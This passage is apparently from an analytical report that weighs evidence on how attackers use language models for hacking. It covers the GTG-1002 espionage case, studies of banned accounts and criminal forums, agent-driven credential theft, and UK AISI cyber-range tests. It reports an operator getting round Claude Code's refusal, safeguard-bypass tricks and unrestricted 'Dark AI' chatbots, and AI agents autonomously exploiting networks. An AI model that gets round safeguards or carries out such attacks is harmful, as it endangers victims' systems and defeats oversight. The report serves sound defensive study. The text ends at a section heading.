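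The story changed as people repeated it. CyberScoop's article opened by saying the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had claimed 30 targets and a handful of breaches. Anthropic's web summary at first gave a speed of thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. More than a month afterwards, Lee repeated the withdrawn figure in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS. Lee also wrote that all the roughly 30 targets were American, whereas Graham testified about foreign governments and global companies.

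In a measured account of the case, a skilled and well-resourced group used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign with familiar techniques, and a few of its roughly 30 attempts succeeded. Given the logs, the group very likely relied heavily on AI. The figure for how much labour this saved is Anthropic's estimate, and the value of what the spies took is unknown.

### A real attack with no known AI in it

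During the night of 11 October 2026, attackers switched on the defrost function of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, and fresh food spoiled. Nobody disputes that the attack happened. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* that the head of Coopérative U, one of the chains, confirmed it the same day and that France's national cybersecurity agency responded. The first counts were fewer than 400 stores. Two days later, the finance minister told parliament that the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to AsiaOne's *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems* (2026).

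The case fails at the second question. The attackers targeted older versions of the software in refrigeration controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. Experts told Politico that the attackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices that were needlessly exposed to the internet. No public evidence shows that they used AI.

Warnings about AI still cited the attack. On 22 October, Gary Marcus listed it among signs of a "perfect storm in cybersecurity" and wrote that AI agents may have facilitated it, but the Wikipedia article he linked to did not mention agents. The attack is memorable because the harm to the supermarkets was real and unusually visible. Without any known use of AI, though, it is evidence only of poor refrigerator security.

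### A sample that was a university prototype

In August 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for unlocking them. As it ran, PromptLock used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write small programs that searched a computer's files, copied some of them and encrypted them. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for security products to scan.

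About a week later, researchers at New York University explained that they had built the program as a prototype for an academic paper and had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. No one had used it to attack anyone.

PromptLock is an unusual case because the AI was real and its role was well documented, but the attack had never happened. ESET had said from the start that the program looked like a proof of concept and that it had not seen anyone use it in an attack, but many headlines left that out. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, the prototype is good evidence of plausibility, but people mistook it for observed use. CyberScoop later compared the university's system with the framework in the GTG-1002 campaign because both handed large parts of an attack to a model.

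### A statistic that counted gangs as attacks

The other disputed case of 2025 involved thousands of attacks. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security, examined roughly 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed about 80% of those in 2024 to attackers who used AI. Others soon shortened this to the claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks.

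Those are different claims. Suppose a gang carries out 100 attacks in a year and uses a chatbot once, to translate a ransom note. All 100 attacks come from a gang that uses AI, but AI played a part in only one, and may have had no effect on it. Counting attacks this way answers the second question for the gang, but not the third or fourth for any attack.

Beaumont criticized the paper in the autumn of 2025 for describing almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without giving evidence. He noted that it even included Emotet, malware that had been inactive for years. MIT took the paper down and said that the researchers were revising it. The true share is therefore unknown, though the withdrawal doesn't show that it is small, and the 80% figure no longer has a source.

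### How a warning can skip the questions

Sean Lawson, who has studied decades of American warnings about cyberattacks, used Marcus's article to show how this sort of mistake spreads. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) identifies four tactics.

Conflation means treating quite different threats as one. Marcus's list grouped AI agents that get into bank accounts with cyberattacks in Japan, a Latin American "cybercartel", deepfakes and disinformation. The combined threat looks bigger than any of its parts. It is also harder to respond to, because a measure that protects bank accounts doesn't help against deepfakes.

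Strategic ambiguity means leaving a claim vague enough that readers fill it in with what they already believe. Words such as "ominously" and "mayhem" suggest severity without naming any damage. The phrase "may have been facilitated by agents" suggests a cause without asserting one, which makes it hard to refute.

Appropriation means using the fear caused by one event to warn about another kind of event. Lawson's second example is an Associated Press report on the French attack. The report said it was unclear whether AI had played any role, then quoted a computer scientist who expected AI to bring more attacks of this kind and suggested that an AI company's experiment might have caused this one. In the extreme form of appropriation, which Lawson calls turning fact into fiction, a writer attributes the event to the feared cause without any evidence.

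Determinism means presenting a future harm as certain. An earlier article, *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), discussed a report that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson complained that news media treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that if serious people are worried, there must be something to worry about. He added that critics of AI companies often object to determinism while using it themselves.

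Lawson's categories help to spot a missing step, but they can't show that a warning is false. "May have" is the right phrase when a writer is honestly uncertain, and readers can tell whether that is the case by asking what evidence supports the "may". The computer scientist at least had a precedent, because OpenAI had breached an Australian health department's website the month before. That made his suggestion possible, but it wasn't evidence of who had gained access to the French refrigerators. A list of varied incidents can also be fair if each one passes the checks by itself.

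### Errors in the other direction

A common mistake among sceptics is to treat a familiar technique as proof that AI added nothing. Beaumont was right that the methods in the GTG-1002 campaign were off the shelf, but a model can raise the number of attempts without changing the method. CSIS mainly argues that AI's contribution so far has been efficiency, and that defenders now have less time to react to attacks they already know.

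The human work that went into the framework can mislead in the same way. In an invented example, a framework takes 1,000 hours to build and cuts the human work on each target from 100 hours to 10. Attacking one target then takes 1,010 hours instead of 100, but the framework saves time overall from the twelfth target on, and 30 targets take 1,300 hours instead of 3,000. So people can have done the hardest part even when the tool more than doubles what the group gets done in the same time, and the advantage grows with each new target for as long as the framework keeps working.

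AI can make a substantial difference to an attack even when a person is involved at every stage. CSIS describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 in which one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers and refine attack code faster. Claude Code refused to help at first, but 40 minutes later the operator had got round the refusal and was running live attacks. The operator directed every stage, so the attack was not autonomous, but CSIS judged that the operator achieved far more than would have been possible without AI.

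Claude may still have been useful to the attackers even though it invented passwords. An unreliable assistant can be worth having if its failures have minor consequences and its user can recognise them. An attacker who tries a false password only fails to log in, whereas a false drug dose could kill a patient. Most of GTG-1002's attempts failed, but a spy agency may consider a few successes out of 30 a good result.

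Finally, investigators may find no evidence of AI because the records they can see would not reveal it. Lee argues that the early stages of the GTG-1002 attacks took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the victims' security teams could not see them. He overstates this, because Claude had to scan the victims' networks to find weaknesses, and a scan leaves traces there. But a victim who finds those traces usually cannot tell whether a person or a model chose the commands or wrote the code. Similarly, the French supermarkets' records may show how somebody reached the refrigerators but not whether a chatbot helped to plan it, so the accurate description of AI's role in that attack is "unproven" rather than "none".

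## Measuring how much criminals and spies use language models for hacking

A well-documented attack shows what AI did in one case, but not how common such attacks are. Two large studies from the first half of 2026 looked at many attackers, and they seem to disagree. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and concluded that attackers were moving toward riskier uses of AI. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) read thousands of discussions on criminal forums and found so little disruption that their main advice to policymakers was "don't panic".

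### The banned accounts

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. The researchers summarised what each user did and matched the summaries to attack techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The median user sought help with 16 techniques.

Most of this help was with preparation. Of the 832 users, 560 (67%) wanted help developing malware, and nearly as many wanted help disguising files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from the first computer an attacker breaks into to others on the same network. Attackers at that stage have to adapt to a live system, so these 54 users were using the model for some of the hardest work.

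The 560 users did not necessarily get malware that worked, or use it on anyone. Many intruders don't need malware, because they can log in with stolen passwords. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware.

The study's most worrying result is that the share of accounts Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six months.

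These ratings come from a score between 0 and 100, which Anthropic calculates by adding three components: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Most risk formulas, like the earlier one for marginal harm, multiply their components instead, so a single zero makes the result zero. Anthropic chose addition so that it would notice people such as a user who has built working malware but has no known victim. As an invented example, suppose each component counts for a third of the score, and this user gets 90% for threat, 90% for the model's contribution and nothing for impact. The user would score 60 out of 100 by addition and 0 by multiplication.

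Calculating the scores by addition makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first. But Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, and someone who scores 60 is not twice as likely to succeed as someone who scores 30. The rise to 56% means that a larger share of the sampled accounts crossed a threshold on a scale of concern. Anthropic went further in its public summary, saying that attackers are using AI in ways that make them "more dangerous". The study found more users seeking help with later stages of an attack, but did not measure whether they caused more damage.

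The score also makes one finding hard to interpret. Users who attempted lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. However, it is also among the most heavily weighted activities in the score, so part of the gap may come from the scoring itself. Their result on technical skill is more informative because they removed skill from the score before comparing the two. The correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skilled users were only slightly more likely than unskilled ones to do worrying things with Claude.

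### How better detection can look like a growing threat

The 832 accounts are not a random sample of hackers, or even of the hackers Anthropic banned. To be in the study, a person had to choose Claude, get caught, and leave enough detail for the researchers to map the techniques. A change at any of these steps can change the percentages. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk.

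An invented example shows that it could explain the whole rise. Suppose that 600 low-risk users and 300 serious ones abuse a model in each of two periods, and that nobody's behaviour changes. In the first period the company catches half of each group. In the second it concentrates on the serious cases:

| Period | Low-risk users caught | Serious users caught | Total caught | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
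| First | 300 of 600 (half) | 150 of 300 (half) | 450 | 33% |
| Second | 200 of 600 (a third) | 255 of 300 (85%) | 455 | 56% |

The true share of serious users is 33% throughout. The total number of bans also barely changes, so it does not show that the company is now catching different people.

The same bias can hide a real increase. If the number of serious users doubled to 600 while the chance of catching each one fell from a half to a quarter, the company would still catch 150 of them. If it also caught 300 low-risk users, as before, it would again report that 33% of the users it caught were serious.

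Guru and colleagues do offer some evidence that behaviour changed. From the first half of the year to the second, account discovery (usually listing the user accounts on a network the attacker has already entered) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while the development of attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This pattern could mean that more users were working inside networks, but it could also mean that the company got better at spotting intruders.

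Anthropic could separate them by running the same detector over the records from both periods, or by having investigators check a random sample of accounts. The next study may be even harder to interpret, because the company has since adjusted its detection to find more of the highest-risk users.

The study also can't show what share of hacking involves AI. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many people misused Claude without getting caught, and even Anthropic can't tell how many hackers used another company's model or no model at all.

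### What forum users told one another

Hughes and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They looked for words such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having a model write software from plain-language requests. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

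Two researchers read a sample of 3,203 threads. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across topics that a computer program had identified. The other 2,603 were all the threads that a language model had flagged as being about AI coding or hacking. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The flagged threads were longer and more obviously relevant, but Hughes and colleagues found that they gave "a wholly misleading characterisation" of the forums compared with the other two samples, which contained much more common and more mundane uses of AI. A threat report that presents only a company's most striking cases can mislead in the same way.

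The researchers found mostly mundane uses. People who could already program used chatbots to fix errors and write routine code, much as they had used search engines before. Beginners gained little, because they couldn't spot the model's mistakes and ready-made attack scripts were easier to use. When one user posted a recipe for disguising malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that if criminals worked like this, a threat analyst would only need to work an hour a day. The researchers saw no credible account of a model finding a new software vulnerability.

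Forum users were also excited about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, but few reported achieving anything with them. People claiming to be the developers of one such product admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that a well-known trick would get the same results from ChatGPT.

AI had made more difference in businesses that were already highly automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and simple fraud. Even there, users described a lot of manual work. Safeguards also seemed to limit misuse. From late 2024, users complained that methods for bypassing them were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models, which were slower and less capable.

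The study has large gaps. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out states and serious organised crime, and open forums reveal little about invitation-only groups. Forum discussion is also a weak proxy for use, since a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it.

Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming hacking, people would be selling tools and guides for it on the forums, as they did with earlier innovations. They found almost no such market. The argument is reasonable, but two of their own observations weaken it. When people asked for AI-driven bots, other users generally told them to use the agents that mainstream companies already offer, so a useful tool need not create an underground market. And when discussion of automated article writing declined, the researchers suggested that the method had started working well and people no longer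 needed to discuss it. A lack of discussion about other uses is therefore only weak evidence that they have failed.

### Why both studies can be right

Unlike the forum study, Anthropic's sample included state-backed spies, such as the group behind the GTG-1002 campaign. Where the populations overlap, the findings are fairly similar. People mostly want help writing code, and few use a model inside a network they have broken into. Anthropic recorded requests, while forum users described the results, which were often disappointing. It is quite possible that hundreds of people asked Claude for malware and that many received nothing better than they could have downloaded.

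The findings differ most on agents. About 80% of the users in Anthropic's sample had misused the agent Claude Code, whereas Hughes and colleagues saw very little use of agents. Anthropic's sampling may explain some of this difference, because it chose accounts with detailed records, and an agent carrying out a long task probably leaves a more detailed record than a short chat.

Neither study covers organised gangs. CSIS cites leaked chats in which members of Black Basta, a ransomware gang, regularly talked about writing phishing emails with ChatGPT. The chats come from only one gang, but they are better evidence than forum posts because the members were not trying to impress strangers.

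CSIS also cites CrowdStrike's view that moderately skilled groups gain the most from AI, though this is a judgement by analysts rather than a measurement. These groups know enough to check a model's output but have lacked the staff to work quickly or at scale. The view would fit both studies, since beginners can't recognise a model's errors and the best spy agencies already have experts.

Reports of state groups using language models come mostly from the companies whose models they use. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes an Iranian group that used AI, including Google's Gemini, to find targets' email addresses and translate material for its lures. A Chinese group asked models to profile valuable targets and to fix commands that failed after a break-in. These examples show that serious attackers use AI, but not how much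 they would have achieved without it.

### When AI makes the attack worse

In a talk in Dublin, Selena Larson discussed the quality of the attacks that reach their targets, which neither study could measure well. According to Coker, she said Proofpoint frequently finds malware that doesn't work, or whose comments don't match what the code does. A group that Proofpoint calls TA4903 used to send convincing emails impersonating American government agencies. After it adopted AI, the text often no longer matched the subject line and attachment, and some emails arrived blank.

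Larson also described an attack from August 2026 in which hackers gave language models the release notes for software updates and had them write code to exploit three browser flaws. The code often malfunctioned and generated so much suspicious activity that defenders could easily spot it. CSIS gives a similar example of two ransomware programs that had the same encryption flaws because both were based on templates from WormGPT, one of the "Dark AI" chatbots.

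Proofpoint can see how attacks turn out, which Anthropic often cannot, but its evidence has its own selection problem because clumsy uses of AI are easier to count than competent ones. A blank email or nonsensical comment reveals the use of AI, while a good AI-written email looks like one from a fluent writer. CSIS reports that Microsoft found people 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails than on traditional ones. Microsoft and Larson could both be right if careful attackers write better emails with AI and careless ones stop checking their work.

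Larson accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale. As with the invented fraudster's emails, more attempts can outweigh a lower success rate. So her examples refute the claim that AI automatically makes hackers better, but they don't show that it has reduced the harm hackers do.

### What industry counts actually count

In February 2026, CrowdStrike announced that "AI-enabled attacks" had risen by 89%, but the summary of its report describes an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". The second version counts attacks by who carried them out, which was also the weakness of the withdrawn MIT paper on ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* gave both versions and opened with the claim that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

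A count of attacks by AI-enabled groups can rise even if the total number of attacks doesn't. Suppose 20 gangs each carry out 50 attacks a year, and analysts know that 9 of them use AI in 2024 and 17 do in 2025. Attacks by AI-enabled gangs then rise from 450 to 850, an increase of 89%, while the total stays at 1,000. CrowdStrike's figure may not have come about this way, but even if the same groups did attack 89% more often, the reasons might be unrelated to AI. CSIS adds that most of the attacks behind the figure used existing methods.

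The label "AI-enabled" will also become less useful as AI spreads. ITPro reported in September that Google's researchers thought one could assume that all threat actors use AI in some capacity. If they do, a count of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries would include every attack.

The 2026 data breach report from Verizon, an American telecoms company, led to a worse misunderstanding. This annual report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. According to Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a software vulnerability and 13% by abusing passwords or other credentials. The 31% includes attacks made with and without AI. Yet Hackread claimed in the headline of *Verizon DBIR* that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, made the same mistake in the title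 of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

The evidence about AI in Verizon's report includes 11 of the 12 months of data in Anthropic's study of banned accounts. Because the two reports cover largely the same accounts, Verizon's is not independent confirmation of Anthropic's findings.

### Agents, and whether the forum findings still hold

The newest evidence concerns attackers who let AI agents do part of the work. In September 2026, Google described an attack from the second quarter of that year. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to set up a group of agents. The agents searched for passwords and other credentials, fixed their own technical problems and switched internet addresses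 without an operator. They collected thousands of credentials in under six hours.

This case is stronger evidence than an account ban because investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response company, traced the campaign from a victim. It also includes an outcome. It doesn't show that an agent could have carried out the whole attack, since the break-in came before the attacker assembled the agents.

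Two days after Google's report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presented cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026), in several of these cases groups of AI agents scouted networks, exploited weaknesses and stole data, while people mainly chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took. One Russian state-linked group planned, scouted or ran live operations against more than 20 organisations, but did not necessarily breach them.

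Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". The cases therefore show what some attackers have managed to do, but not how many can do it. Anthropic also tries to estimate uplift in each case by looking at speed, scale and depth. Uplift is the right thing to measure, but the estimate depends on Anthropic's view of what the same attacker would have done without Claude.

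Google published its latest report on 16 November and promoted it with the line "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one framework exploited flaws without human input. The software's makers had already fixed these flaws, but the framework analysed each update to identify what it repaired, then built an attack on machines whose owners had not yet installed the update. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, notes that the stage Google says attackers have reached still involves at least one human operator. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said the attacks did not use groundbreaking methods but exploited unfixed problems much faster and at greater scale.

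Hultquist and Larson agree more than their headlines suggest. Both describe attackers using models to turn software updates into attacks, and both think AI mainly speeds up familiar methods. They disagree about how well it works. Larson's example failed noisily in August, while the framework Google described succeeded at least some of the time by November. The difference may be due to the attackers' skill, the models they used or how easy their targets were. Google used its announcement to promote a product that defends against such attacks, which is a reason to look for confirmation from other investigators.

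The findings of Hughes and colleagues still describe what people on open forums were doing up to December 2025. They are a much less reliable guide to late 2026, and the researchers warned that an innovation that year might change what they had found. By December 2025 they had seen no credible case of criminals using a model to find new vulnerabilities, but in May 2026 Google reported the first criminal group it had caught with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop, according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix.

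Tools may also be spreading. In October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised defenders on intrusions by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks, which connect agents to the methods of professional security testers. Hughes and colleagues had found almost no tools like these for sale or under discussion.

Underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Google attributes this to growing demand, which would suggest that criminals now find the tools more useful than forum users did in 2025. But prices can also rise because stolen accounts have become scarcer, and buyers may want cheap computing power for something other than hacking.

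This evidence comes from security companies' investigations rather than a new reading of the forums, and none of it shows that beginners have become capable hackers. The finding that safeguards hold back unskilled users is the most likely to be out of date, because it depended partly on open-weight models being poor substitutes for commercial ones. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic's September report included no misuse of the company's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos, so it too provides little evidence of what attackers can do with the strongest models of late 2026. Repeating the forum study with the same search terms and random samples would show whether the market that was missing in 2025 has since appeared.

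## Judging what hacking tests of AI models show about real attacks

Past misuse is a poor guide to what attackers could do with the strongest models of late 2026, because few known cases involve those models. Researchers can test them directly. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Such tests are better evidence about a model than the traces attackers leave, but they are weaker evidence about real attacks because the researchers choose the target, supply the model and don't need to make money.

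### What each kind of test measures

The simplest test is a set of questions. Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda of the technology company Cisco used one in their February 2025 paper, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They wrote 100 requests that a hacker might type into a chatbot during an attack, such as to fix some code. Three leading models of the time complied with 90 to 99% of the requests, but answered only 33 to 55% correctly. A question set measures what a model knows and whether it will share it, but not whether the person asking could use the answer.

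In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to exploit a flaw in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI grades its puzzles from beginner to expert level, which calls for ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, succeeded on expert puzzles 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation, though, and the model can assume a solution exists. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that puzzles are unrealistically simple and poorly represent defenders who monitor their systems.

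Other tests have a model look for unknown flaws in real software. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of such flaws, some decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In November, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) described similar results for software inside internet-connected devices. These discoveries matter outside the laboratory immediately, but a flaw is only a possible way in. An attacker also needs a victim who runs the software, a way to reach it, and a plan for what to do next.

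A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether a model can combine these skills. The model gets a starting point and a goal, and has to choose and carry out every step between them. This is the closest of the tests to a real attack, though how close depends on what the designers put into the network.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so its ability to attack the industrial part was hardly tested.

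*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If a model's true success rate were 45%, two batches of ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had finished that test.

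AISI concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. The test networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

The institute built Zero Energy to answer part of that question. This range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design and build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak path for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that this one did not. The models had to gain administrative control of the research network, and AISI gave them no instructions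 on how to do it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. It may not always succeed, but twelve straight successes would have less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra covers only runs that finished. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges.

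The conditions of a hacking test matter as much as the scores. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest list of them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. A configuration error also gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do with that access, but much weaker evidence that they could have gained it themselves.

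Other differences from real life may have made the test harder. The network was small and tidy, with no real users to make mistakes and no forgotten old equipment. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations use, though it is hard to guess whether this made the test harder or easier. AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance. So Zero Energy does not simply show an upper limit on what the models could do to a real company.

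AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI reserves this rating for a model that can, without human help, develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, found that the earlier of the two models could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this success did not extend to fully hardened ones. Both findings can be true because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy, for example, followed many good practices but had nobody watching for attacks.

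### Is the finding from early 2026 out of date?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably run whole attacks without people. Their evidence ended in December 2025. The April results were broadly consistent with their finding, since a model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts is not reliable. By December 2026, the finding no longer held for simulated networks, including one with reasonable defences.

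It has held up better for real attacks. The most automated operations that Google described in November still involved at least one human operator. That doesn't show that a human was necessary, since a criminal may want to supervise an expensive operation even if the software could run it alone.

### The case against reading risk from test scores

Lukošiūtė and Swanda made the best-known case that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A hacking test identifies the hazard and measures how reliably a model performs the task, which is only part of estimating how often the hazard will occur. The frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the model, which is more likely if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little skill or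 helps them evade defences. The consequences depend on who the attackers are, whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda supported this with two cases in which real harm had lagged behind research. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT could by then write fluent emails. Another count of phishing dropped suddenly after March 2023, apparently because a provider of free web domains had shut down. Writing the email was probably never the difficult part. The second case was images altered mathematically to fool a computer. Thousands of papers had studied the technique over a decade, yet the pair found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals had used it to cause harm in working systems.

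When they applied their framework to chatbots that answer attackers' questions, they judged the risk moderate. The models only sped up familiar work, and a user still needed to know enough to ask the right question. Someone who saw only the compliance rate, which was at least 90%, might have been much more alarmed.

Their central point still holds after the results of 2026. Zero Energy shows that two models can take over a particular network, but it doesn't show how many criminals will try it or what they will gain. AISI also did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

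The reassuring judgement is out of date because it depended on the models of 2024. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that agents often needed custom software and "immense skill" to set up, which would slow adoption. An agent that works out its own steps from a single goal removes much of that obstacle. They also said they might worry more if an open-weight model without safety training became much more accurate, or if someone automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close to the first of these.

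Lukošiūtė and Swanda also considered the objection that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. They replied that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection looks stronger now. Between April and December, models in range tests went from occasionally succeeding on a weak network to consistently succeeding on a much better one. A defender who waited for matching evidence from criminals would have lost most of a year. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's critique has had some practical success, though, since AISI now reports costs alongside scores, as they asked researchers to do.

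### Access, and what filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model that can solve a cyber range helps an attacker against a real victim only if the attacker has access to the model. Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public and let selected technology vendors use it to find and fix flaws in their products. OpenAI can monitor and ban customers who use its Astra models. Neither approach works once a developer has published a model's weights.

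Moonshot, a Chinese developer, took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing security-related material from two stages of training before it published the weights in November 2026. It then tested how well this model and a version trained without those cuts could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published one 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

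The unfiltered version had gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and filtering removed only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to train the model to hack. Much of the ability came from its broad training in coding, which Moonshot kept because customers want it. Someone with the weights could also try to train the model on the material that was filtered out.

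Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so releasing it did not extend the frontier of hacking ability. On Moonshot's own test, the model also scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open rival, at 85.7%. Both comparisons use a baseline that moves as other models improve, so they don't show how much open models as a group have improved. Maier also notes that outsiders could not check results from an in-house test.

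AISI's outside check of 8 December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the open model matched Anthropic's closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify or trick it. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

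That fits AISI's July estimate, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that open models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap holds, people will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. This is an extrapolation from a handful of models, and AISI warned at the time that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

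### Safeguards and the people who would have to beat them

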